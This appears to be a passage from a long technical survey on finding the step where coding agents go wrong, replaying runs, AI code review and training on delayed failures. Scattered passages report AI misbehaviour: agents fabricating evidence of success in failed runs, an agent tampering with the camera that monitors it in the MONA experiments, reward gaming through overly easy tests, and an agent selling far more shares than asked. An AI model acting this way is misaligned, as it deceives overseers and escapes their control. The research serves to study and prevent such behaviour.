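Who&When, the dataset that accompanies the definition, has 184 failed runs from systems in which several agents work together on general questions, often by searching the web. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs but the exact step in only 14.2%.

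Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The models found the exact step in 43% to 52% of the short runs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. There are so few long runs that each is worth 3.6 percentage points, so the models' ranking on them means little.

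The closest equivalent for coding agents is RootSE, which Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) built from runs on real software repositories for *TrajAudit*. They started with 500 candidates and removed those with unclear tasks or tests of unstated requirements. They then kept only runs that failed exactly one test, since several failing tests might come from several mistakes. This left 102 runs, with more than 5,000 steps in total. Two annotators labelled every run separately. Their agreement was 0.78 after correcting for chance, and they settled their differences with a third expert.

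The annotators also tested some of the labels. In 30 randomly chosen runs, they corrected the labelled step without looking at the developers' fix and let the agent continue. All 30 runs then succeeded. This is much stronger evidence for the labels than reading alone, but it doesn't show that the labelled steps were the earliest decisive ones, because the annotators didn't try correcting earlier steps. They also don't report how often the agent succeeded when it resumed from the same point without a correction.

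TrajAudit, an automated method, uses a language model to guess from the failing test and its error message which part of the work went wrong. Ordinary software then hides most tool output, keeping only code changes and text with words such as "exception" or "fail". A second model reads the shortened run and opens hidden output when needed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, TrajAudit found the exact mistaken step in 52.0% of runs without a reference solution and 49.0% with one. The best competing methods reached 30.4% and 38.2%, respectively.

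Wang and colleagues suggest that a correct solution didn't help because it draws attention to the code changes and away from earlier mistakes in planning. But the gap is only three runs, so it could easily be chance.

### Why the methods point too late

When TrajAudit chose the wrong step, the step it chose came after the real mistake 81% of the time, and the wrong choices were 14.5 steps late on average. It did worst on mistakes in the first fifth of a run, finding 19% to 26% of them, compared with 54% to 57% of those near the middle. An early misunderstanding leaves no visible change from good work to bad, because everything after it follows the same wrong plan.

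Stack traces likewise lead engineers to the invoice formatter instead of the line that kept the pointer. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "downstream contamination". In one of its examples, an agent clicks the wrong link and spends many steps trying to recover, and those failed attempts look worse than the click. The paper's method scores each step for signs of error, then raises the scores of earlier steps that the suspicious ones relied on.

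*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes these connections more explicit. A language model records which steps used which earlier results, picks out suspicious steps, and traces where their errors came from and where they spread. A final judgment then selects from these candidates. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When runs. Removing the traced connections while keeping the same candidate steps lowered accuracy to 40.2%, which suggests that the connections help find the mistaken step. But DeFA found only 17.2% of the mistakes in runs of 33 steps or more, and coding runs are often that long.

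AgentRx checks each step against rules that it derives from the descriptions of the agent's tools, any written policy, and the run so far. For example, if a shopping assistant says there are 11 T-shirts available, a rule can check that count against the tool's output. A language model then reads the list of violations and chooses the critical step. This gives the reader evidence to check, but a real violation can still be a symptom of an earlier mistake. In one run, an agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF, but AgentRx blamed a safety block that came later, at step 51.

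### Scores that cannot be compared

The published accuracies range from below 6% to above 80%, and much of that range comes from the test sets.

| Method and test set | Exact step found | What affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| TrajAudit, by Wang and colleagues, on RootSE | 52.0% | The method sees the failing test and its error message |
| TrajDebug, by Qi and colleagues, on SWE-Bench Pro runs | 24.4% | Runs average 120 steps, and the method is told only that they failed |
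| DeFA, by Deng and colleagues, on Who&When | 52.7% | General questions, and about two thirds of the runs are short |
| DeFA on part of Who&When Pro | 80.3% | Researchers planted the errors |
| AgentRx, by Barke and colleagues, on cloud incidents | 82.5% | The median run has three steps |

The planted errors are much easier to find. When Deng and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 a whole run and asked it to find the mistake, it was right 17.9% of the time on Who&When and 69.7% on Who&When Pro. The score on cloud incidents is also less impressive than it looks, because a language model reached 80.2% without AgentRx's rules and checks.

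Comparing methods on the same runs is more informative. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 86 failed runs from SWE-Bench Pro. TrajDebug found the exact step in 21 runs, the best directly prompted models in 15, and AgentRx in 5. On Who&When, Deng and colleagues report 52.7% for DeFA and 38.6% for AgentRx, using the same model for both. Both groups ran the competing methods themselves, and each group's own method came first. Neither group tested TrajAudit.

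The labels also differ. Qi and colleagues had three annotators judge each run, with suggestions from three language models, but nobody ran the corrections. They started with 110 coding runs and dropped 24, about a fifth, because no two annotators chose the same step, even though the annotators were trained and had the failing tests. Dropping those runs makes the test fairer, but a team investigating a real failure can't skip a run because it is unclear.

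Finding the exact step may matter less if the aim is only to help an agent try again. Qi and colleagues had an agent attempt 100 coding tasks, then gave it feedback on the ones it failed and let it retry them. The number solved rose from 72 to 81 with TrajDebug's feedback, and to 80 with feedback from a model simply asked to find the mistake. Retrying without feedback would probably have solved some of the failed tasks too.

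### Do early mistakes cause late failures?

People often describe an agent failure as one early, unnoticed mistake that ruins the rest of the run. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found good support for this in 1,184 failed runs of command-line tasks, using 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The median run had 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared at about step 16.

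In one run, at step 2, a command to enter a project's folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong place. It learned of the problem at step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

Qi and colleagues instead found that critical errors in their coding and customer-service runs often came in the middle or later part. They attribute this to the agents spending many steps gathering information before making an important decision. RootSE doesn't clearly support either account. About 41% of its mistakes occurred while the agent was looking for the right code, 42% while it was writing the change and 11% while it was checking the result.

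These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks, models and labelling rules all differed. An agent that has to explore a large repository can't misread the important file until it has found it. But it isn't safe to assume that the critical mistake comes early, and the first mistake in a run is often not the one that matters. In a sample of 50 failed runs, mostly not about coding, Qi and colleagues counted 381 mistakes, or more than seven per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the mistakes that weren't critical, though this figure is rough because annotators often disagreed about what happened to a mistake afterwards.

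The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that the mistake usually comes well before the first visible sign of trouble, wherever in the run the mistake happens. An investigator should therefore read backwards from that sign and continue past the first plausible error.

Catching the mistake during the run would be better, but this is hard. Zhao and colleagues had a separate model read unfinished runs and flag those that were already beyond recovery. Even when given the task's requirements, the model caught only 28.8% of them. It almost never flagged a run while the agent could still recover.

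### Why an agent is harder to replay than a program

Checking whether a step was the decisive error requires restarting the old run from the middle. The debugger rr can return to any point in a program's run because processors are mostly deterministic. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) explains why this fails for agents. A language model can give different replies to the same prompt even with its randomness setting at zero. The agent's tools read files and websites that may have changed since the first run. Retries can also change how many times a step runs.

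Software can get around this by saving every reply from the model and the tools, then returning those replies during a replay. This reproduces the original run but can't show what would have happened after a correction. If an investigator changes step 5, the agent's next prompt is new and has no saved reply. The model has to continue live, so the result will depend partly on chance.

One success after a correction is therefore weak evidence. Suppose the shop resumes the session just before step 5, twenty times without help and twenty times with a corrected step 5. If the agent writes safe code in 4 of the first group and 18 of the second, step 5 clearly matters. If the counts are 15 and 18, the original failure may have been mostly bad luck.

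Chronicle addresses the narrower question of whether a change to the software around the model would have stopped a past incident. It records the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision. A developer can then replay some of these from the record and run the others live with new code.

In one example, a user asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, and the agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's recorded request against a new version of the trading tool, which limits the value of a sale, and passes if the tool blocks the sale. If a replayed step runs more or fewer times than in the recording, Chronicle reports an error instead of continuing with the wrong data.

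Chawla and Koul tried this on six incidents. All six tests failed with the faulty tools and passed with the repaired ones. The researchers then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the tests caught 51 of them. Most of the changes they missed made no difference for the recorded input, and none let the recorded unsafe action through. When the tests also replayed the tools' old output, they caught none of the changes, because the changed code never ran.

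This is a small demonstration. Each incident had only three steps and used a simulated model, and each test covered only one recorded input. The researchers wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together.

The shop could use the same idea by replaying the agent's edit against a new pre-merge check. If the check sends two overlapping orders, it should reject the edit. The replay would then guard against someone weakening the check later, but it wouldn't show whether the next model would make the same assumption about memory.

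### When the failure appears months later

All of these test sets start with runs already known to have failed. The order service's agent passed every test, so its run was a success by the shop's own measure, and the definition of a decisive error doesn't apply. The shop would first have to write a test that exposes the wrong addresses and regrade the old run with it. It would also need the link from the commit to the session and a saved copy of the trajectory.

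Storage space is not a serious obstacle. The 102 runs in RootSE contain about 30 million characters, or about 0.3 MB per run. At that size, a company with 1,000 agent sessions a day would collect a little over 100 GB of text in a year. The rr recording of a Samba file server, described earlier, would exceed that amount in about four hours.

Keeping the trajectories in a usable form is harder. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) that capturing them takes more than ordinary logging, because teams need a standard format and a way to search long, noisy records. They also say that current testing tools give little support for replaying failures. There seems to be no published figure for how long teams keep trajectories.

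A summary is easier to read, but it may leave out evidence that later matters. Nobody summarising the speed improvement in March would think to note that the agent never opened the buffer code. The agent's own final report is even less reliable, since Zhao and colleagues found that agents made up evidence of success in 26% of failed runs. The shop should keep the full sequence of actions and tool outputs. To resume the session, it would also need the original code, the tool versions and settings, and the same model, which may no longer be available.

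Even with all of this, somebody has to judge what the agent could have known at the time:

| What the investigation finds | Was there a mistaken step? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the buffer code and misunderstood it | Yes, when it drew the wrong conclusion | Have it test such conclusions by running the code |
| The agent could have read the buffer code but didn't | Yes, when it assumed the memory would last | Have it check who owns memory before keeping a pointer |
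| The buffer code was in a repository that the agent couldn't open | Perhaps, since it could have asked | Give it access or document the rule |
| The server began reusing buffers only after the agent's change | Probably not | Examine the later change instead |

Zhao and colleagues judged that in 57.9% of their failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error. The most common mistake was acting on an unchecked assumption, as in the second row. But those tasks had written requirements and a test at the end, whereas a defect that surfaces months later often breaks a rule that nobody wrote down.

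Hindsight can also make a correction look more reasonable than it was. Agents in the Foresight-SWE benchmark could usually avoid a hidden defect once researchers told them about it. If an investigator corrects step 5 by writing "the server reuses this buffer", the agent will probably succeed, but only because the correction gave it the answer. A fairer correction would be "find out how long this memory lasts", which the agent could have thought of without knowing about the failure.

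## Reviewing the code instead of judging its output

A code reviewer can object on the day of the change, before the faulty line has run, whereas an investigation of the agent's session starts only after something has visibly gone wrong. The objection is about one change, so the location and author are already known, and the hard part of review is noticing the fault.

In the order service, a reviewer would need to know about code the agent didn't touch to object with confidence. That code includes the server's reuse of buffers and the later invoice job. A reviewer who knows about neither can still ask how long `request.address` stays valid. That question would be enough to reveal the problem if the author looks up the answer instead of repeating the assumption behind the edit.

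### Guiding an agent by pictures alone

In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) tested what happens when a person never looks at the code. Claude wrote scripts for Blender, a 3D graphics program, to place a house, two or three trees and one or two cars in a scene. A human evaluator saw only the finished image and commented on it. A run succeeded if every object was present, stood on the ground, had a plausible size and didn't overlap another object.

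| Group | What the instructions contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | General goals | 0 of 10 runs succeeded |
| B | Goals with numerical limits | 0 of 10 runs succeeded |
| C | Algorithms to use, such as one for detecting collisions | 0 of 10 runs succeeded |
| D | A rule to leave the ground out of collision checks | All 3 tests succeeded within 3 rounds of feedback |

In three consecutive runs in group C, the evaluator's comments led the agent to remove a bug and then reintroduce it. The agent's script first counted the ground as an obstacle, so every position for a tree or car caused a collision and the script ran out of time. The evaluator saw only that objects were missing, and said so. The agent then rewrote the placement code and left the house out of the collision checks, so objects overlapped. When the evaluator pointed this out, the agent put everything back into the checks,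 including the ground, and objects went missing again.

The comments were accurate, but each visible problem had several possible causes, and the image didn't show which one was responsible. TraceCoder reports a similar pattern in ordinary code, where models given only pass or fail results could alternate between wrong versions.

The comparison with group D has several weaknesses. Groups A to C stopped after two rounds, while group D could take three. The instructions in group C also told the agent to check against all objects in the scene, which made the mistake more likely. The hint in group D gave the agent the answer, so the result shows that the agent could finish the job once it knew the cause, but not that a reviewer would have found the cause by reading the script. The study also used only one evaluator, one task and one family of models.

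An agent working on ordinary software usually gets more information than a picture. A log message showing that placement had timed out after repeated collisions with the ground might have ended the circle, and Wang and Wang suggest giving evaluators such signals. In another respect, though, their task was easier than the order service's, because a missing tree is obvious at once, unlike a wrong but well-formed address.

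### Letting the reviewer open other files

At OpenAI, a model reviews every internal pull request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that most earlier systems gave the model only the diff (the list of changed lines), perhaps with a little surrounding code. The researchers instead let GPT-5 open the whole repository and run code. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and further training for code review improved it again. They added both abilities at once, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from reading more code and how much from running it.

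*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) seems to show the opposite, since adding related code and test outlines to the prompt lowered the overall review scores of all eight models tested. But these models couldn't open files or run anything. A fixed procedure chose the extra code, and the whole prompt was only about 2,500 tokens, or a few pages. In the order service, a procedure that collected the functions around `accept_order` could easily miss the code that refills the buffers. A reviewer with access to the repository can search for other code that writes to that memory.

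Access doesn't give a model everything it needs. In the developer survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% said that AI comments can be wrong because the AI lacks unwritten knowledge about the project, and 28% mentioned code or documents outside the change. If the rule about buffers exists only in a colleague's memory, somebody has to write it down before a model can use it.

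OpenAI tuned its reviewer to avoid false alarms, even at the price of missing some defects, because developers stop using a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to have a positive expected value:

$$P(\text{right}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{wrong}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the pointer is unsafe. Tracing the defect later and cleaning up the database would take 40 hours, checking the comment takes one hour, and a false alarm loses trust that we value at another hour. Posting the comment then has an expected net benefit of 0.1 × 40 − 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 2.1 hours, even though it will be wrong nine times out of ten. A reviewer that posts only what it is sure of would not post it. This is a problem for delayed defects because a reviewer tends to be least sure when the evidence is outside the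 diff.

Code authors at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Results elsewhere vary widely. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a company where developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, while *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites research in which 60% to 70% of model-written comments stayed unresolved. The first paper also warns that an edit or a closed discussion doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem. A code author could respond to a comment about the pointer by making the invoice formatter skip bad addresses, and the comment would still count as resolved.

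Ignored comments can also be right. In a talk about the OpenAI system, Trębacz describes dismissing comments on her own code, then finding after an hour of close study that the model had been correct.

### How many defects model reviewers catch

Human reviewers also miss many bugs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in approved commits.

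*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents CRBugBench, the largest recent test of models, built from 1,000 real bugs in 98 open-source projects. Each model reviewed the changes that had introduced the bugs, without being told that they contained any. Claude Opus 5 did best. Its five highest-ranked comments included the known bug in 79.6% of cases where a human reviewer had caught it before the merge, and in 64.2% of cases where people found it only afterwards. The second figure matters more here because those bugs had escaped the project's own checks.

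Yang and colleagues also report that people and the model together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. That number depends on how they built the benchmark, because they chose half the bugs from ones that people had caught. This fixes the human score at 50%, and the model adds 64.2% of the other half.

The odds of detecting a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff as when finding it needed outside knowledge. A model that catches half of the bugs that need outside knowledge would therefore catch about 72% of comparable visible ones. On 800 further tasks from one large company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%. In that set, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source set, but this difference explained just a fifth of the drop.

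Even these results may overstate how well the reviewers catch distant defects. Yang and colleagues used SZZ to link bugs found after merging to the changes that introduced them, but SZZ can miss a bug's origin when the fix is in other code. The benchmark may therefore be missing cases like the order service.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, split the results more finely. Engineers checked 1,505 review comments and marked how much code a reviewer would need to see to make each one. The models are older, and the issues include more than defects:

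| Reviewer | Found, if the diff is enough | Found, if the file is needed | Found, if other files are needed | Share of its comments that matched a known issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without extra code | 50.7% | 43.8% | 42.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extra code | 45.8% | 40.5% | 38.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an agent in Claude Code | 12.0% | 16.8% | 13.8% | 39.9% |

The first two reviewers did worse when the evidence was elsewhere, but by less than one might expect. They wrote roughly twenty times as many comments as the agent, so some of their hits may be lucky guesses. The agent missed far more issues, but its comments were right much more often. Models, including the two in the table, had written about three quarters of the known issues, which probably helped those two.

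CRBugBench doesn't count false alarms. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured both false alarms and missed errors with newer models. They collected 90 agent-written patches for Django that had passed a benchmark's tests. After stricter tests and a check of every label, 55 patches were classed as wrong and 35 as correct. Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the repository and run its own tests, accepted 67% of the wrong patches on its lowest effort setting and 45% on high effort. It rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches at every setting. Claude Haiku 5.5, a much cheaper model, accepted 51% of the wrong patches on high effort and rejected 4 correct ones.

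False alarms were therefore rare, and misses were common. But for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task description may never have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. The same argument would apply to the shop, since nobody told the agent that invoices might print after the server had reused the buffer.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems, which used older models such as GPT-5.2 and worked from the diff, found only about a third of 174 known defects. Pereira and colleagues had removed defects that a reviewer couldn't infer from the code change itself, so the order service's bug would probably not have been included. One commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the known defects, even though 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judges its reviewer by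 how helpful the comments seem could miss how few defects it finds.

### Projects that merge without review

If review catches defects, projects that skip it should have more trouble with agent code later. Xia and Miller looked for this pattern in 177 of their open-source projects. For each project, they estimated how quickly later commits edited agent-written lines relative to human-written lines, then tested whether six project characteristics predicted that ratio. Only the share of pull requests merged without review was a statistically significant predictor. Each 10-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a ratio about 6% higher, so a project that merges half its pull requests unreviewed would have a ratio about 25% higher than one that merges a tenth unreviewed.

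The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 12% for a 10-point rise. All six characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

The study also doesn't show that review prevents defects. Projects that skip review may be younger, change direction more often or give their agents rougher work, and any of these could lead to more editing. The ratio counts all edits made after the merge, including new features, so review can lower it without preventing any failures. For example, a reviewer may ask the author to fix an unclear variable name before the merge, when somebody might otherwise have fixed it a week later.

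A more convincing test would randomly assign low-risk agent changes within the same projects to review or no review, then count the confirmed failures each group caused over the following year.

### Speed, trust and shared blind spots

The most practical objection to review is that people can't keep up. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should take over because they can consider the full file, the tests and the history of every changed function together, at any hour. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. In CRBugBench, a review by Claude Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97.

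However, an agent can read the right code and still miss the bug. Across the models Yang and colleagues tested, agents opened the file with the defect in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They recommend combining model and human review, with more effort for large and mixed changes, where models miss more. That is sensible on average, but it would give the order service's one-line edit the least review. The shop would do better to also require a person to review any change that removes a copy or keeps a pointer to shared memory.

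Reviewers also tend to trust plausible code and confident explanations. In one CRBugBench task, from the browser-testing tool Selenium, a code comment and the pull request description both stated what a condition was supposed to do, but the code did something else. Every model approved it. If the shop's agent had written "request memory lasts as long as the order" above its edit, a reviewer might have accepted that too.

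People can also trust the reviewer too much. Trębacz says that some developers at OpenAI have begun to treat the reviewer's approval as a sign that code is safe to deploy. Results from Shen and colleagues suggest that approval can be weak evidence that code is correct. If 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, about 9% of the patches Opus 5.5 approves on medium effort are still wrong.

Finally, a reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may make the same mistakes. OpenAI uses one underlying model to write and review code. Authors acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on human-written changes, and the reviewer found known problems less often in Codex's code. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. The gap could reflect shared blind spots, but agents and people also work on different kinds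 of change, and authors may respond differently to comments on code they didn't write.

There is little evidence so far for the obvious precaution of having a second model review the code. When Yang and colleagues pooled three reviews of each change, reviews from three different models found slightly fewer bugs than three from the same model. The changes in their benchmark date back to 2015, so people wrote much of the code. The experiment therefore can't show whether a different model is better at catching an agent's mistakes. Testing that would require several models to write changes and each to review all the others' work.

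In the order service, the agent went wrong because it never opened the buffer code, and the same model might well notice the problem if it read that code. What the reviewer reads may therefore matter more than which model it is. A team that uses one model for both writing and reviewing can start the review in a fresh session and leave out the author's explanation, so that the reviewer doesn't start by assuming the memory lasts as long as the order.

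## Training agents when the failure comes after the reward

Developers can train coding agents by using test results and review verdicts as rewards, but only if these arrive before the training software updates the model. In the order service, the pointer passed the tests and would have earned the full reward before the first wrong address appeared.

### What enters the update

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and an update makes the actions from high-scoring attempts more likely. One attempt, from the task description to the final patch, is an episode. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, give the usual setup for coding agents. The reward *R* is 1 if the final patch passes a set of held-out tests and 0 otherwise. The update follows

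$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} (R - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where π(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*) is the probability that the model takes action *a<sub>t</sub>* in situation *s<sub>t</sub>*, and ∇ gives the change to the model that would raise it. The baseline *b* is often the average reward of several attempts at the same task. If six of eight attempts pass, *b* is 0.75. Every action in a passing attempt then gets a push of +0.25, and every action in a failing attempt gets −0.75.

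*R* is the only part of this formula that depends on whether the code works, and its value is final when the episode ends, so a failure three weeks later doesn't change it. Training reinforces two passing attempts at the same task equally, even if the code from one of them later prints thousands of wrong addresses.

Keeping episodes open until failures appear isn't practical. The main training run of Li and colleagues took about 40 hours, while the median repair in the Foresight-SWE benchmark came 88 days after the original change, more than 50 times as long. The formula also averages over attempts by the current model, which would have changed by then. Developers could still use the old episode to train a later model, but they would first need to know which episode caused the failure.

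Training on tests can still reduce delayed defects by accident. An agent that learns to read the surrounding code will probably pass more tests and also make fewer mistakes that surface later. Training on tests becomes a problem when a method that passes more tests also causes more failures afterwards.

### A shortcut that pays

This example uses invented numbers. An agent can work carefully and pass the tests on 80% of tasks, or take a shortcut and pass on 85%. In 30% of all shortcut attempts, the code passes and later causes a failure that takes away one unit of reward, the amount a pass earns. Careful code never causes such failures.

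With later failures included, the average value per task is 0.80 for the careful method and 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55 for the shortcut. The test-based reward leaves those failures out, so it is 0.05 higher for the shortcut (0.85 against 0.80). That gap would be the same if each failure did a thousand units of damage.

Suppose the developers now feed the failures back, taking one unit from whichever change they blame. They blame the right change for a fraction *q* of the failures. The remaining blame falls equally on both methods, so it cancels out of the comparison. The shortcut's advantage becomes

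$$0.05 - 0.30\,q$$

and the careful method wins only when *q* is more than one sixth.

| Failures blamed on the right change | Method that training favours | Advantage per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shortcut | 0.05 |
| 10% | Shortcut | 0.02 |
| One sixth | Neither | 0 |
| 50% | Careful | 0.10 |
| All | Careful | 0.25 |

If somebody notices every failure, one sixth looks easy to reach, since Claude Code found more than three quarters of the commits that caused the bugs in the Java test. If two thirds of failures go unnoticed, the developers have to attribute more than half of the rest correctly. The threshold also rises when failures are rarer. If 6% of shortcut attempts lead to a failure instead of 30%, *q* has to exceed 83% with every failure noticed, and below 5% even perfect attribution isn't enough. A larger penalty per failure would lower these thresholds but make every wrong attribution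 more harmful.

The weakest assumption is probably that misplaced blame falls evenly. For example, bisection can wrongly identify a harmless commit as the cause when it only exposed an old defect. If both methods are equally common and all misplaced blame lands on careful changes, *q* has to exceed 58%. How much an agent can learn from delayed feedback therefore depends on how accurately failures are attributed. Even when the developers find the right session, they have to penalise all of its steps or work out which one was wrong. The best methods for finding the wrong step miss it about half the time on coding runs.

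### Turning a late failure into an early test

Once somebody has traced a failure, developers can avoid the attribution problem by testing for that failure during training. The shop's engineers could write a test that sends two orders and delays the first invoice until the server has reused the buffer. If the developers add this test to the training task, every attempt that keeps an unsafe pointer fails before its episode ends. In the illustration, new tests would reverse the preference for shortcuts if they caught more than one sixth of those that now pass but fail later.

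The test has to give the same result every time, because random results would add noise to the reward. Li and colleagues reran their candidate training tasks three times and kept only those that behaved consistently. This filter probably also removes many tasks that could teach an agent about timing.

Training on a test written after one failure might teach an agent only to avoid that failure. To teach foresight more generally, developers would need many tasks like those in Foresight-SWE, where the hidden tests include some that people wrote months later for a repair. Some of those tests would check requirements that were impossible to guess, so the training would penalise the agent for bad luck.

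### Rewards for single steps

Much recent research on rewards for coding agents concerns the shorter delay between a step and the test result at the end of the same episode. Under the formula, a passing attempt reinforces all of its steps, including the useless ones. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) adds a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps against a written rubric. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) studies such models as an alternative to reinforcement learning that takes less compute, and *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) refines the test-based reward without a separate reward model.

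Li and colleagues instead test how an attempt would have ended if the model had acted differently. They choose up to four steps in an attempt, favouring edits and moments when the model was uncertain. For each step, they restore the repository to that point, have the model take a different action, and let it finish. The step's credit is the original test result minus the alternative's. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 39.1% for the team's reproduction of SWE-TRACE and 36.4% for ordinary training. The method used 321 GPU-hours, compared with 188 for ordinary training, but ordinary training reached only 36.7% when given the same amount of time on the same hardware.

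These are real gains, but the method can't penalise the shop's agent for using a pointer. That attempt passed, so its result is 1, and subtracting the alternative's result of 0 or 1 can't make its credit negative. If the tests included a speed target and the alternative missed it by copying the address, the unsafe edit would get the highest possible credit.

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, run the tests after every edit in a second copy of the repository. They score each state of the code as

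$$p - 0.1\,[\text{any test broken}] - 0.5\,b$$

where *p* is the share of failing tests that now pass and *b* is the share of previously passing tests that now fail. An agent that has repaired two of four failing tests and broken five of a hundred others scores 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.375. A step's reward depends on how much it changes this score, so breaking something and then repairing it gains nothing. The agent also gets a small reward for finding relevant files, which can simply mean the files in the developers' own fix. Opening the buffer code would then earn nothing if the reference solution didn't change it.

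The most promising of these methods for delayed defects may be the one that relies least on running tests. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stop attempts early and have a language model score them against a checklist, with items such as whether the agent checked for regressions after an edit. Models trained on these scores solved 51.6% of test tasks, compared with 49.7% for models trained on full attempts and test results, and their training used 52.7% fewer tokens. The checklist scores and test results favored the same attempt in only about 60% to 65% of the pairs the researchers compared, so a reward can evidently differ a lot from test results and still train a good agent.

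Yao and colleagues keep a new checklist only if it improves the prediction of test results. An item such as "Did the agent find out how long this memory lasts?" would get little weight if the answer didn't affect whether the code passed the tests. A team could instead choose the items from its own record of past failures.

### Rewarding a forecast instead of a result

In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun made the general case for judging how work is done rather than its results, in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. For many important tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead, results arrive too late to train on, but people can evaluate the reasoning today. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, for example, because they understood its parts and its deployment plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun also argue that a system trained on outcomes will eventually find ways to score well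 without doing the task well. They concede that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training" on any single measure, and that in computer vision and language processing it has beaten more structured systems. That advantage matters less when defects appear late, because the measure used in training doesn't include them.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a version of this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training credits a step with its own reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA credits it with its own reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be:

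$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + \text{forecast}_t$$

The overseer can be a person or a model, but must not base the forecast on what happened next. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain that an agent can still learn long plans this way if each step makes sense to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not coverage, and the program was rewarded for passing them. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but very easy, and programs that passed them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA, using the same rewards for each step, led to lower training scores but better programs. Delayed defects get through in a similar way, but this was a small demonstration with two steps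 per episode, and the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines the longest of the original tasks, in which an agent moves boxes around a grid and can interfere with the camera that monitors it. In the original data, the agent interfered in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training and in none with MONA and a perfect overseer. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with trained models. The best of these also prevented interference, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Short training may explain much of the difference, because that run had 1,536 training steps and the original had about a million.

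MONA has two drawbacks. The overseer has to foresee the harm, and the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, so its performance may fall. In the order service, the agent would no longer be rewarded for the pointer edit because the tests passed. But the overseer would mark the edit down only if they knew about the buffers, and would otherwise reward it as a neat optimisation. For a single bad edit like this, MONA offers about the same protection as a code review of each step, and would miss the same problems. Farquhar and colleagues say that it doesn't stop an agent from gaming the reward within one step.

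Feeding past failures into the forecasts is risky too. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the gaming returned. An overseer could perhaps still draw general lessons from old incidents, but nobody knows how much of this is possible under MONA before the gaming returns.

### Would the code cause fewer bugs later?

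In an online debate about MONA, a sceptic argued that a lab would need good evidence of hidden problems before it accepted weaker performance to avoid them. The effort might be better spent on other precautions, such as using less capable models where possible.

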